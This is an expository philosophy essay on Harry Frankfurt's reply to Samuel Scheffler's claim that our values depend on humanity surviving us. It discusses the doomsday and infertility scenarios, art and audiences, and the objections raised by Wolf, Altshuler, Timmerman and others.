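# Harry Frankfurt's "How the Afterlife Matters": his reply to Samuel Scheffler on human survival and value

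## Scheffler's argument that our values depend on humanity outliving us

"How the Afterlife Matters" is a short commentary by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) on the work of Samuel Scheffler, also an American philosopher. It appeared in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), by Scheffler, Frankfurt and colleagues. Scheffler argues in that book that much of what we value depends on our confidence that other people will go on living after we die. Frankfurt thinks Scheffler overstates this dependence. In a passage that Altshuler quotes in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Frankfurt objects that things we value for their own sake could still matter to us even if humanity were about to end. He also doubts that our wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler makes it sound.

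Scheffler uses "afterlife", or "collective afterlife" where he needs to be exact, to mean the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. He does not believe that anyone survives death.

### The lectures and the book

Scheffler, who teaches at New York University, presented the argument in March 2012 as the Tanner Lectures on Human Values at the University of California, Berkeley. NYU Law (2012) gives the lecture titles as "How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do" and "How the Present Depends on the Future". A seminar with commentators followed on the third day. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the published text of the lectures, Scheffler thanks Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Susan Wolf for their comments at Berkeley. A book followed a year later. According to the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it combines the two lectures with a third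 on death and includes commentaries by these three and Niko Kolodny, with Scheffler's responses.

Frankfurt had spent much of his career on caring and love. As Quinn explains in a review of *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt held that things become important to us because we care about them, and that love is centrally a disinterested concern for the existence and good of what one loves. His disagreement is friendly, and he credits Scheffler with opening "a new and promising field of philosophical inquiry", a remark Blumenthal-Barby quotes in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*.

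### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asks how it would affect the rest of your life to know that you would live a normal span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He admits that any answer is a conjecture nobody can verify, and that it might depend on details he has left out, such as whether other people know too. Still, he thinks few people would be indifferent on the ground that they will be dead by then, so it seems that things we never experience can matter to us. He also thinks few would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the suffering it would end before deciding whether the news was bad, and he infers that we care about more than getting the best consequences. Most of us, he thinks, would feel profound dismay, much of it about the particular people, institutions and ways of life we treasure. He sees "something approaching a conceptual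 connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last.

By "us" Scheffler means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many they turn out to be. He is thinking mainly of people who, like him, expect no life after death. He doesn't claim that his argument holds for everyone, so a single reader who would carry on untroubled does not refute it. But the more such readers there are, the less we can learn from his argument about human valuing in general.

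Scheffler expects people not only to grieve but also to find that many of their activities matter less to them. He means that we might see less reason to engage in an activity and believe less strongly that it was worthwhile. We might also become less emotionally invested in it, so that we felt less eager at the prospect, less pleased when it went well and less disappointed when it went badly. In the extreme case we would see no reason for it, feel nothing about it and think it worthless. These changes match his general account of valuing, which includes emotions and dispositions to act as well as beliefs. On this account, a scientist who still called her research worthwhile but could no longer see a reason to go to the laboratory would value it less than before.

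Scheffler's example is the search for a cure for cancer. A cure may be a long way off, and even the best research done today may be only one step towards it. By cutting the future short, the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will ever find one. Even if someone found a cure immediately, its main benefit, preventing death and suffering, would last only a very short time. Scientists might well become much less motivated to look for one. Scheffler generalises that a project is especially vulnerable if its success may lie well in the future, or if its value comes from benefits to large numbers of people over a long period. Cancer research meets both conditions. Much other work in science, technology and medicine meets at least one, as do many efforts to reform institutions, build infrastructure or protect the environment. Procreation is also vulnerable, because people would be less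 inclined to have children who could outlive them by no more than thirty days. Scheffler later adds projects that serve a particular tradition, community or nation.

Scheffler accepts that it is irrational to pursue a goal one knows to be unachievable, but he thinks this does not explain what is odd about the cancer example. Researchers work cheerfully towards a cure they do not expect to live to see. Their own deaths do not make the work seem pointless to them, but the deaths of everyone else soon afterwards would. He returns to this comparison throughout the lectures.

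Scheffler finds the effect on creative and scholarly projects "less clear" than the effect on such goal-directed work. A novel or a work of history has no practical aim like that of cancer research, but its author usually has an actual or imagined audience in mind, and after doomsday there would be none. He asks whether historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists would all carry on as before, and replies, "Perhaps, but the answer is not obvious." Projects focused on personal comfort and pleasure seem to him the least likely to suffer, although he wonders what people would find comforting or pleasant in such circumstances.

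### The infertility scenario and the afterlife conjecture

The doomsday scenario is a flawed test of how much humanity's survival matters to us, because the asteroid also kills everyone you love who is still alive thirty days after your death. That prospect would horrify most people even if the rest of humanity survived, and the horror is strong enough to hide whatever else they might feel. Scheffler thinks the survival of loved ones lets us picture the future as a social world in which we still have a place, more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. Someone could therefore suggest that the people we love are the only ones whose survival after our death matters to us.

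The cancer example already counts against this suggestion, since a researcher's interest in a cure need not rest on affection for particular people. To strengthen the case, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which human beings have become infertile, no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is gradually dying out. Nobody has to die early, so if the prospect still appals us, the premature deaths of loved ones cannot be the explanation. Scheffler allows that people devoted to particular nations or traditions would still be distressed, because these would end sooner than they otherwise would.

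James imagines a listless, depressed population. Even sex has lost its appeal, and the government opens pornography shops to maintain interest in it in case the infertility proves temporary. Scheffler grants that a novelist's speculations have no special authority, but he too finds it plausible that such a world would suffer "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair". He also goes further than he did with the asteroid, asking whether people might enjoy nature, literature, food and drink less as well. He reasons that we think of these as ingredients of a good life, and that our idea of a whole human life may tacitly place it in a chain of lives and generations. Without that chain, we cannot assume that people would find reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal as rewarding. He expects some readers to find this implausible, and he thinks individuals would differ more over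 these pleasures than over cancer research.

The argument does not depend on everything James imagines. Scheffler assumes only that people in an infertile world would come to doubt the worth of many of their activities, see no reason to continue them, and feel detached from them. He finds this assumption, which he calls "the afterlife conjecture", plausible and hopes others will too, but he stipulates that it is true and does not claim to have proved it. His conclusions are therefore no more secure than a guess about how people would feel in circumstances nobody has faced.

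Scheffler applies his conjecture to many activities, but in the second lecture he lists exceptions. Relief from extreme pain would surely still matter. Friendship would probably remain considerably important, though friends normally draw on interests outside the friendship, which might be weakening. Putting a hotel on one's property in Monopoly would be no more pointless than before.

### How the dependence works

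Scheffler makes two claims about the afterlife. The first is that it matters to us in its own right, so we want there to be people after us whatever else their existence may do for us. The second is that many other things matter to us now only if we are confident that people will outlive us. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might grieve at the thought of human extinction and still find their work just as worthwhile.

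One could object to the second claim that many things are conditions of our caring about anything. Without oxygen, for example, we would be dead and nothing would matter to us. Scheffler considers a closer parallel, a mineral deficiency in the diet that caused people to lose confidence in the value of their pursuits. Nobody would conclude that the mineral matters more to us than our own future existence. He finds two differences between the mineral and the afterlife. First, we care about the continuation of human life for its own sake, but we don't care about the mineral in that way. Second, the approaching end of humanity would strike us as a *reason* why other things mattered less, whereas a deficiency would merely cause the loss of confidence. A cancer researcher who learned of the asteroid could cite it to explain why the work no longer seemed worth doing, but a patient who learned that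 a missing mineral had caused her apathy would have no grounds for thinking that her work had become less worthwhile.

People who treat humanity's end as a reason are taking a view about what is actually valuable. Scheffler opens the second lecture by separating three theses that are easy to confuse.

| Thesis | What it says depends on the afterlife |
|---|---|
| Attitudinal | Whether many things matter to us depends on our *confidence* that there will be an afterlife |
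| Evaluative | Whether things are in fact valuable depends on there actually *being* an afterlife |
| Justificatory | Whether we have good reason to attach importance to things depends on there actually *being* an afterlife |

Scheffler illustrates the difference with an imaginary drug that induces a false belief in humanity's future. Suppose you have lost heart because you know there will be no more people. He thinks you would not expect taking the drug to make your activities valuable again, which suggests that we take their value to depend on the future itself and not on our beliefs about it. Now suppose an all-powerful being offers you a choice between the drug and a real human future in which you could justifiably believe. You would not regard these as equally good ways of making things matter to you. With the drug you would care about your projects again, but you would be mistaken to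 do so.

The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It indirectly supports the idea that we tacitly *accept* the other two, but we might be wrong to accept them. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) sets these distinctions aside for simplicity and reconstructs the argument as a single step from our reactions to the two scenarios to the conclusion that a valuable life depends on a collective afterlife. Scheffler is more guarded. He finds it implausible that people would be making a mistake if they gave up on cancer research, earthquake safety or securing the future of a community. He is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who learns that humanity is dying out and loses confidence in the value of his planned research on Bulgarian military history. Scheffler leans towards saying that the historian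 has discovered that the value of such work depends, more than we had realised, on its place in an ongoing human history, but he allows that the research may be as valuable as ever and the historian may have misjudged it.

### The limits of egoism

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long. People know this, yet they do not treat it as an emergency, and few conclude that their activities are not worth pursuing. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive dies no sooner than they otherwise would, and the only difference is that no new people are born. If the afterlife conjecture is true, we would regard this as a catastrophe, and many of our activities would lose their point for us. Scheffler concludes that, in certain "functional and motivational respects", the coming into existence of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of those we love.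 He takes this to reveal a limit to our egoism.

Scheffler claims that our capacity to go on finding things important depends more on confidence in humanity's survival than on confidence in our own. He does not say that we care more about humanity than about ourselves in every context, and he does not deny that many people are terrified of dying. His claim is primarily about how much we depend on future people, and only secondarily about how hard we would work on their behalf.

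In some contexts, though, Scheffler believes we would also put humanity's survival first in our choices. He imagines a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only human being on earth, with everyone else dying immediately. He says he would choose the earlier death without hesitation, and he suspects many others would too. He warns against treating this preference as a sign of hidden altruism. Insofar as it reflects more than his dependence on those who come after him, it stems mainly from his conviction that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people.

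## Whether things valued for their own sake need a human future

In Scheffler's clearest case, the search for a cancer cure, people work mainly for a future result. But Frankfurt argues that music, friendship and creative activity matter to us partly for what they are, according to Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, a page of study questions on his commentary. An evening with a friend may bring useful advice or a lift home, but most people would still want the evening without them.

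### The argument and the artist

Frankfurt argues that we value some things at least partly for their own sake, so their importance to us does not rest entirely on the importance of anything else, including the people who will live after us. These things could therefore go on mattering to us even if we learned that there would be no such people.

Scheffler had picked out comfort and pleasure as the pursuits least likely to lose value without a human future. Frankfurt replies, on page 135 of the book in a passage Altshuler quotes, that "whatever we value for its own sake" would keep its value. That could include many more activities, such as playing the cello, learning about the stars and talking to an old friend, which people don't usually do just to be comfortable.

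Frankfurt's main illustration is an artist who produces a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel. He thinks this may be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even though nobody will be around to admire the work after doomsday. A composer who finished a quartet at thirty and died at eighty would still have fifty years in which other people could play it and listen to it, although later generations would never hear it. Susan Wolf argues similarly in her commentary in the same volume that people facing extinction could still find the time and motivation to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

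The argument does not apply to a project valued only for its later benefits. If a researcher cared about a cancer cure only for the lives it would save in coming centuries, she would have no reason to care about it once she knew that nobody would be alive then. Few projects are purely instrumental, though. A biochemist who lost hope of saving lives could still be fascinated by how cells divide. Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, writes that the end of humanity would "significantly undermine" people's reasons for work like cancer research, but he deliberately avoids saying that it would remove them altogether. He leaves open that the research may have some intrinsic value, perhaps because it is difficult and requires ingenuity developed over years of specialised work, and he refers readers to page 134 of Frankfurt's commentary.

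### What "does not depend entirely" leaves open

Frankfurt says that when we value a thing for its own sake, its value to us "does not depend entirely" on the importance of something else. But a thing can depend only partly on something and still be impossible without it. A lamp's light also depends on electricity, but there is no light without the bulb. Frankfurt needs the stronger claim that painting would keep at least some of its value to us without a human future. Scheffler could agree that we value painting for its own sake and still hold that we do so only on condition that human life goes on.

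We value many things for their own sake but only under certain conditions. A father may treasure dancing at his daughter's wedding for its own sake, but the same dance would mean little to him if the couple had called the wedding off. Scheffler describes the afterlife as a condition of other things mattering to us. He claims that people who paint or read rely on there being a human future, not that they do these things to bring one about. So the fact that we value an activity for its own sake does not settle whether it would still matter to us without a human future, and Frankfurt has to appeal to particular cases.

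Frankfurt's example of the artist is inconclusive. An artist's satisfaction usually includes the thought that the work was worth making. If doomsday shook her confidence in that, she might feel little satisfaction when she finished, so the example will mainly convince readers who already expect her confidence to hold. Frankfurt introduces it with "surely", whereas Scheffler at first said only that the answer was not obvious for creative work. But later in the same lecture, Scheffler lists creative projects among those that humanity's end would threaten, arguing that their perceived success tacitly depends on how "an imagined future audience" receives them.

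Even if Frankfurt is right that the artist's work would keep some of its value, Scheffler can still say that it would lose some. He claims in the first lecture that without confidence in the afterlife, many things would cease to matter to us "or would come to matter less". Both views are consistent with a painter who still enjoyed her work but missed the thought that people might look at it in two hundred years. The IEET essay calls Wolf's objection modest because it does not completely deny that the afterlife helps give our present lives value, and Frankfurt's objection is modest in the same way.

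Frankfurt and Scheffler still disagree about how many activities would lose importance, and how much they would lose. This matters to Scheffler because his afterlife conjecture is about "many" activities. If art, scholarship and music all kept most of their importance, the loss would fall mainly on projects with distant goals, and his prediction of widespread apathy would look much too pessimistic. If these activities lost most of their importance, Frankfurt would still be right that some things can keep some value without a human future, but people would have little of that value left to enjoy.

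### Whether reading a novel depends on history

Scheffler had already suggested in his first lecture that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might become less rewarding if humanity faced extinction. He thinks it plausible that the prospect would have a "generally depressive effect" and reduce people's capacity for joyful activity of many kinds. P. D. James's protagonist, an Oxford don, keeps turning to books, music, food and wine, but finds that pleasure comes rarely and is hard to tell from pain. Frankfurt could accept all this as psychology without giving up his argument, since a bereaved person may be unable to enjoy a favourite symphony for months and never doubt that it is worth hearing.

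Scheffler also suggests that these pleasures may owe some of their significance to a life's place in a chain of generations, and this other suggestion is harder to reconcile with Frankfurt's view. A reader would still value a novel for its own sake, but she would do so against the background of a history she expected to continue. Scheffler adds that we cannot even be confident that we would consider any life good in a world without a human future.

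He offers this as a possibility that we should not dismiss, but he does not explain how later generations could give significance to a meal. The idea is easier to understand in the arts. Dawid Misztal, who translated the book by Scheffler and colleagues into Polish, sides with Scheffler in his preface. He is sure that at least some activities we value in themselves would seem much less valuable if we could no longer see them as part of a history of progress, tradition and innovation. But much of that history has already happened. A composer in the last generation could still build on Beethoven's quartets or rebel against them, though she could not expect a younger composer to do the same with hers. That loss would be serious for someone who hopes to have influence, but much smaller for someone who plays the quartets at home.

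The kind of human future we expect matters too. In his responses at the end of the book, Scheffler allows that matters might be different if we expected our successors and their values to be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved" (p. 196). Berel Dov Lerner quotes this remark in a review of the book and takes it as an admission that human survival alone might not be enough to support our valuing. The remark fits the idea that creative people want heirs who can take up what they have made, but we can't infer from it how much the work would be worth to them without any heirs.

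### Making things for an audience

Altshuler defends Scheffler against Frankfurt's example of the artist by arguing that valuing a thing differs from valuing the work of producing it. A philosopher facing doomsday might still believe that philosophy is intrinsically valuable but see no point in writing more of it. Altshuler suspects it is "overly Romantic" to think that most artists and philosophers work only because the activity satisfies them. He grants that a few people may need to express themselves so badly that nothing would stop them. But making things is nearly always hard work, and doomsday may take away the motivation for it, so even an artist who badly wants to express herself could be unable to start.

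This distinction only partly answers Frankfurt, because his example already involves producing a painting, not just admiring one. Altshuler also says that producing something might seem pointless even if it were immensely satisfying, but many people would think immense satisfaction is reason enough to do it. His case is stronger when the satisfaction comes only after drudgery, as it does with many novels.

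Altshuler then imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, before anyone can discover it. Altshuler suspects that most of us would not pass the time there by writing a reply to Scheffler, though we might not want to admit it. A person could find Scheffler's thesis interesting in itself, know that she could not think it through properly without writing, and still have no motivation to write. The example helps Altshuler's case because people usually write a reply to tell somebody something, and we might expect a different answer if Frankfurt had a violin to play instead.

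Altshuler argues that we get satisfaction from making something for an audience. He says that experienced philosophers do not treat peer review only as a means to an end, because the quality of their work becomes apparent only when others appreciate it. He also holds that receiving honour for a work is part of what makes a person worthy of honour, so an achievement without an audience is in an important sense incomplete. The audience may be imaginary, but he doubts that an artist who knows nobody will ever see her work could perform for an imaginary audience with much conviction, unless she were unusually good at deceiving herself.

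Altshuler recognises that Frankfurt can answer that the island cuts a writer off from his contemporaries. The example may therefore show only that we need other living people, not that we need future ones. One can add that the story allows humanity to flourish elsewhere for thousands of years, yet Frankfurt still does not write.

Altshuler replies that we need approval to be ongoing, because otherwise our work might merely suit a fad. He also borrows Scheffler's idea that a creative work is a move in a continuing conversation. He observes that fashionable work would do rather well under doomsday, since it could advance a career for as long as universities kept hiring and granting tenure. He concludes, against Frankfurt, that doomsday would damage our pursuit of intrinsic value much more than our pursuit of instrumental value.

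But lasting approval does not obviously require people who outlive the artist. Many fads pass within a few years, and a novelist who published at thirty could have decades to see whether readers kept coming back. Altshuler also wants an audience after the author's death because he believes that creative work embodies something of its maker, and that a future audience lets the maker partly survive. This would explain why many artists care about posterity, but an artist who did not want to survive through her work could ignore future audiences.

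Timmerman describes a case in which future generations were never going to see the work. Alice has agreed to carve a grand ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph or film it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Alice knows this and expects to have no influence on the art world beyond the guests. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman argues that if Scheffler's speculations are right, Alice would be inclined to think her sculpture less valuable than before, though not worthless, because the tradition of sculpting will die out. Yet the same people will appreciate it in the same way and to the same degree. He is not sure anyone would react like this, but he thinks the reaction would be misguided.

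The cases differ both in who will see the work and in whether humanity goes on.

| Case | Who will see or read the work | Humanity's future | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's artist | Living people, until thirty days after the artist's death | Ends | Making the work may still be enormously satisfying |
| Altshuler's island | Nobody | Can continue elsewhere | Most of us would not write |
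| Timmerman's ice sculpture | The guests on one night | Ends | The work is no less worth making |

Readers who share the judgements about the island and the ice sculpture have some reason to think that an audience matters a great deal to creative work, and that the human future matters to it mainly because it provides audiences. This favours Frankfurt, because his artist still has a living audience.

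The ice sculpture is a special case, however, because Alice never hoped it would last, whereas a novelist who had hoped for readers in the next century would lose that hope. Timmerman accepts that reasonable people have different intuitions about the sculpture. He also stipulates that the guests will enjoy it as much as Alice had expected, which is one of the things in dispute. Scheffler suspects that people who knew they were the last might lose their appreciation of visual art, in which case Alice's guests would no longer care much about the sculpture.

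## How people would react to humanity's end, and how they should

According to the study questions from Oxford University Press, Frankfurt also claims that people would probably respond to the end of human life in different ways. One retired teacher might start drinking heavily, for example, while her neighbour learned the violin. Scheffler forecasts widespread apathy and despair, but he too says there would be "interesting differences" between individuals. He and Frankfurt therefore disagree mainly about whether people's reactions would still follow a common pattern.

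### How much variation the conjecture allows

Scheffler's use of "we" leaves room for dissenters. He compares it to what the philosopher David Lewis called a "wait-and-see" use. In Lewis's account, someone who calls a thing valuable starts by claiming that all mankind is disposed to value it. If challenged, the speaker narrows the claim to everybody nowadays, then to the two people talking, and finally to the speaker alone. Scheffler gives up the claim about all mankind from the outset.

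Scheffler's afterlife conjecture allows for some variation in how people would react. It requires people to lose confidence in many activities they used to value, but not necessarily the same ones. One person might give up gardening and another politics. But if half the population carried on much as before, the conjecture would describe only a temperament, and we would want to know why only some people had it. Scheffler does not say how many people must share the reaction, so it is hard to say what would show the conjecture to be false.

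Lerner suggests two reactions that differ from the ones Scheffler expects. If everyone were going to die soon after him, he would be very careful about his own safety. He is also not at all sure that people in an infertile world would despair, because people turn to religion when reason leaves no room for hope. Scheffler mainly discusses people who expect no life after death, but they too might go on hoping for a baby.

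### The novel as evidence

Scheffler takes much of his picture of despair from P. D. James. Her protagonist describes an "ennui universel" that spread like a disease once people believed human infertility was permanent, bringing lassitude, constant headaches and more suicides. He says the only people who escape it are those who lack imagination or are too egotistical for any catastrophe to disturb. James therefore allows for different reactions, but her protagonist blames defects of character when people are untroubled. Frankfurt's artist, who enjoys making a painting that will soon have no viewers, need not have either defect.

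Scheffler credits James, and Alfonso Cuarón, who directed the 2006 film, with thinking seriously about the subject and wanting audiences to find their stories plausible. This is weak support, because a bleak world suits a story about an unexpected pregnancy, and a good novelist could probably make a contented last generation plausible too.

The misery in the story also has other causes. Avram Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that people in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, and that this hoarding helps break down their society. In the film, factions go on fighting even after a child is born. People might dread such a world simply because they would grow old without nurses or farmers.

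Scheffler anticipates this worry in his first lecture, where he imagines that robot carers could guarantee the last generation's comfort. He does not believe that people would then face extinction as calmly as they now face their own deaths. Many readers will agree, but people could dread extinction without the loss of confidence that the afterlife conjecture predicts.

### Disappointed expectations

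Perhaps people in an infertile world would despair only because most of them had grown up expecting humanity to last, whereas we all grow up knowing that we will die. If so, a generation that had always known it would be the last might be no more troubled by extinction than we are by our own mortality.

Scheffler agrees that a change of expectations could have a dramatic effect, just as it would if we had believed ourselves immortal and discovered the truth in middle age. But he finds it implausible that growing up knowing that humanity would end would "support" people's confidence in the value of their activities, and at least as plausible that they would lack this confidence from the start. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which requires only that the knowledge would not undermine their confidence.

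Ordinary life offers some support for the objection, since children learn that everyone they know will die and still want to become vets or footballers. Altshuler argues that we stay composed about death because our projects are adaptations to mortality. People who had always known they were the last generation might similarly adapt by choosing work they could finish. However, Altshuler says that one of the main ways we adapt is by taking part in work that later generations will continue, which the last generation could not do.

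Disappointment can also be a good reason for grief. Timmerman observes that people who want children choose homes, careers and partners with that hope in mind. Universal infertility would make the sacrifices they had made for it pointless, and take away goods that schoolteachers, youth coaches and paediatricians had counted on. He argues that such people could reasonably lament the loss even if other goods took its place and their lives went just as well overall. But they would be mourning particular hopes, and new plans might ease that grief. Scheffler predicts a loss of confidence that would extend to people who never had those hopes.

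### Wolf and the homework problem

Even if most people would lose heart at the prospect of extinction, they might be wrong to do so. Susan Wolf focuses on how people ought to react, which the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers the more philosophically interesting question.

Wolf accepts that the news would be disorienting at first, but she sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it" (p. 128) and go back to making beautiful things, learning and helping one another. She uses an example from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which the schoolboy Alvy Singer sees no point in doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day end. Alvy's worry is funny because the end is billions of years away. On Scheffler's view, he would have a point if it were only about eighty years away. Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then, since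 he would have plenty of time to use what he learned.

The example raises a difficulty for Scheffler, who accepts that humanity will end eventually. As Lerner puts it, if it is absurd to worry about an end billions of years away, it is not clear why we should worry about one millions, thousands or even hundreds of years away. Scheffler replies, "I do not claim to have a solution to the Alvy Singer problem" (p. 189 of the book).

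For some projects, Scheffler may not need a precise cutoff between an end that is too near and one that is distant enough. Planting an orchard makes sense if you have fifty years to enjoy the fruit but not if you have a month, even though nobody can say exactly how many months would be enough. Cancer research is similar, because its benefits build up over time. The problem is harder for reading or scholarship. If these owe their value to a place in a continuing human history, Scheffler has to explain why a history that will end in a billion years can give them that value and one that will end in eighty cannot. Altshuler suggests that we imagine the eventual end as so remote that our species seems practically eternal. That may explain why the distant end doesn't bother us, but it doesn't show that we are right to be troubled only by a near one.

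Wolf does not claim that she can persuade someone who shares Alvy's standards. According to Matthew Pianalto's *What's the Point If We're All Going to Die?* (2024), she suspects that Alvy's question may be "unanswerable", since nothing can matter to someone who thinks that only permanent things matter. Pianalto takes her to advise getting over the desire for permanence, and he notes that pessimists may dismiss this as a way of coping. But Scheffler can't side with these pessimists, because he thinks that many of our activities matter now, and the pessimists' standard would already make them pointless.

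Wolf and Frankfurt both expect that we would still value much of what we value now if we learned that humanity was going to end, but for different reasons. Frankfurt bases his argument on activities that we value at least partly for their own sake. Wolf also includes helping people, which can be worthwhile purely because of what it does for them. Someone who drives a sick neighbour to hospital need not see any value in the driving itself. Wolf's argument therefore covers much useful work that Frankfurt's does not.

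Wolf and Frankfurt would also say different things to someone who had already lost heart. Wolf can tell him that he still has good reasons to act. Frankfurt would find this harder to say, because he had long held that things become important to us because we care about them. If he is right, a man who has stopped caring about painting may not be overlooking anything, and two people could react differently to extinction without either being mistaken.

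### Replacement projects

Wolf argues that people would still have worthwhile things to do. Timmerman goes further, arguing that most people could still have lives as valuable as they had expected. Suppose a young cancer researcher learns that humanity is infertile, so her research will add less value to her life than she had reasonably expected. In Timmerman's terms, new projects compensate her if they raise the total value of her life to at least what she had expected. He limits his claim to cases in which society does not collapse, the population is as large as it is today, and most people have many years left.

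Timmerman gives four reasons for thinking that compensation is possible:

- Most people do not work mainly for the distant future, and the commonest jobs at every level of income seem to serve people who are already alive.
- Extinction would create new work, such as counselling people in distress and finding homes for children whom more couples would want to adopt.
- People could stop making sacrifices for later generations. They could drive wherever they liked and use up the earth's resources, which would make them more comfortable, though it would not necessarily give their lives more meaning.
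- Plenty of valuable projects already exist, above all the fight against global poverty. If the researcher left her laboratory, another qualified scientist would probably replace her, but by giving to effective charities she could save hundreds of people who would otherwise have died.

Timmerman thinks the existing projects are the most important reason. Scheffler would find this reason hard to reject, because he accepts that relieving extreme pain would still matter in an infertile world. The new work is less encouraging, since a boom in counselling would be a sign of how unhappy people were.

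It may seem odd to say that fighting poverty makes up for extinction, since the researcher could have fought poverty all along. Timmerman answers with a story about the Griswolds, a family who spend years studying art before a trip to the Louvre. The museum burns down the night before their visit, so they go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday. They are right to be sorry about the Louvre, but the fire was good for them overall, because they would not have taken the better trip without it. The researcher could similarly end up with a more valuable life than she would have had in the laboratory. Still, the Griswolds could have chosen the better holiday without the fire. Timmerman shows that extinction need not leave people worse off than they expected to be, but the best life open to them might still have been better with a human future.

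Frankfurt also sets aside much of what Scheffler predicts by assuming that society holds together. This is reasonable in an argument about how people ought to react, because the collapse Scheffler fears would come largely from people giving up. But one determined person could do little about poverty if the charities, banks and shipping companies had lost their staff.

### What evidence could settle the matter

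Peter Stone, a political scientist who reviewed the book by Scheffler and colleagues, doubts that anyone can make good predictions about these scenarios. Nobody has lived in a world without a human future, or in anything like one, so he sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it, including his own. To learn what difference a human future makes, we would have to compare people who have one with people who don't, and everyone we can observe has one. Stone also complains that Scheffler often defends his view by denying that the opposite is certain. Scheffler's reply about disappointed expectations has this fault to some extent.

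Stone's objection counts just as much against optimistic predictions. If we cannot trust Scheffler's forecast of apathy, we also cannot trust Frankfurt's confident prediction that an artist would find her work enormously satisfying. The objection is weaker against arguments about what people ought to do. We can know that the last generation's sick members would need care without knowing how that generation would feel.

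Hiller draws a more hopeful conclusion and urges philosophers to work with social scientists. He thinks that how much we value future generations compared with present ones is an empirical question, and he cites page 140 of Frankfurt's commentary for a similar concern. Economists have found that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, although Hiller grants that consumer choices may not reveal people's deepest values. Psychologists have also studied "generativity", a concern for future generations that tends to deepen later in life. These findings bear on how much we care about our successors, but they don't directly address whether we would lose interest in our own work without them.

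People's judgements about extinction can shift easily. In an experiment Stefan Schubert describes, he and his colleagues asked participants to compare three outcomes, including a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people and one that killed everyone. Significantly more participants judged the step from 80 per cent to everyone to be the greater difference when the researchers reminded them to consider the long-term consequences and that humanity could recover only from the smaller catastrophe. A clear majority did so when told that humanity, if it survived, would have an extraordinarily long and good future. The experiment measured how bad people thought extinction would be, not whether they would go on painting or going to work, but a survey about Scheffler's scenarios could be just as sensitive to what it prompted people to think about.

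Lerner notes that Scheffler cites no psychological research, but wonders whether he needs to know how people would really behave. Scheffler wants to clarify the values we have now, and the reactions we imagine in comfort may be a better guide to those than the behaviour of people traumatised by an apocalypse. Pianalto mentions research suggesting that reminders of death can impair analytical reasoning, which is one reason not to treat the last generation as the best judges of what is worth doing. A survey of ordinary people could then be useful even though none of them has faced extinction. If their answers varied as much as Frankfurt expects, Scheffler would have to say whose values he was describing.

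## Why we want humanity to continue

A painter who worked happily through humanity's last decades could still be very sorry that nobody would come after her. Frankfurt accepts that we want humanity to continue, but his view of this wish is less flattering than the one many readers find in Scheffler. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, for example, credits Scheffler with "a more altruistic construal of the human condition".

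### Needing people and caring about them

On pages 137 and 138 of the book, Frankfurt imagines that we lose our contemporaries instead of our successors. Much of what we care about would then lose its importance. He infers that we need there to be other people, now or in the future, who are in some way aware of us. He grants that this limits our individualism, but he doesn't think it limits our egoism, because we can need people without caring about them for their own sake, as a comedian might need an audience.

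Frankfurt adds that we hope for successors who will share our values or at least appreciate what we have done for them. For example, a landowner who plants an avenue of oaks for people to admire in two hundred years is thinking partly of himself.

Scheffler could accept much of this, since he had already warned against reading hidden altruism into a preference for humanity's survival, and his main point was that we depend on future people. But he also holds that the continuation of human life matters to us in its own right. If the comedian were distressed to learn that every theatre would close after he retired, we would think he cared about comedy and not only about his own applause.

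That distress would be unselfish, but it need not be altruistic. People can want a language to survive without wanting this for the benefit of future speakers. Similarly, someone could want humanity to continue without being moved by the welfare of future people.

In a footnote to his first lecture, Scheffler asks what we want to survive. He imagines that human beings are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on earth. If we wanted only successors who shared our values, nonhuman persons with those values would satisfy us just as well, and human beings without them would not satisfy us. Scheffler thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values. But he also thinks we want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we would not welcome, and he doubts that we would find the new species just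 as good. If he is right, we want more than Frankfurt's appreciative successors, although Scheffler admits that such questions are extremely difficult to answer.

Hiller discusses a story about Abraham Lincoln that the philosopher Joel Feinberg used to test claims of selfishness. Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs, then says he did it only because leaving them would have bothered him all day. Feinberg replies that it would not have bothered him unless he already cared about them. Hiller thinks we need to know more about Lincoln, because if he would happily take a pill to get rid of the feeling, it is doubtful that he valued the pigs.

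Many people would probably refuse a pill that made them indifferent to human extinction, which would suggest that they stand by their concern. Hiller is more pessimistic. He suspects that people already take a metaphorical pill when they use their phones, jobs and families to avoid thinking about the suffering of others.

### What natural selection explains

Frankfurt suggests that our desires for the species to survive may have little significance beyond the fact that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires" (p. 138). The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this reductive and over-familiar. To judge Frankfurt's suggestion, we need to separate the cause of a desire from its object, and both from whether there is any reason to have it. Humans probably evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy. But a child who wants a doughnut wants the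 doughnut, not the energy, and her parents may still have good reasons to say no.

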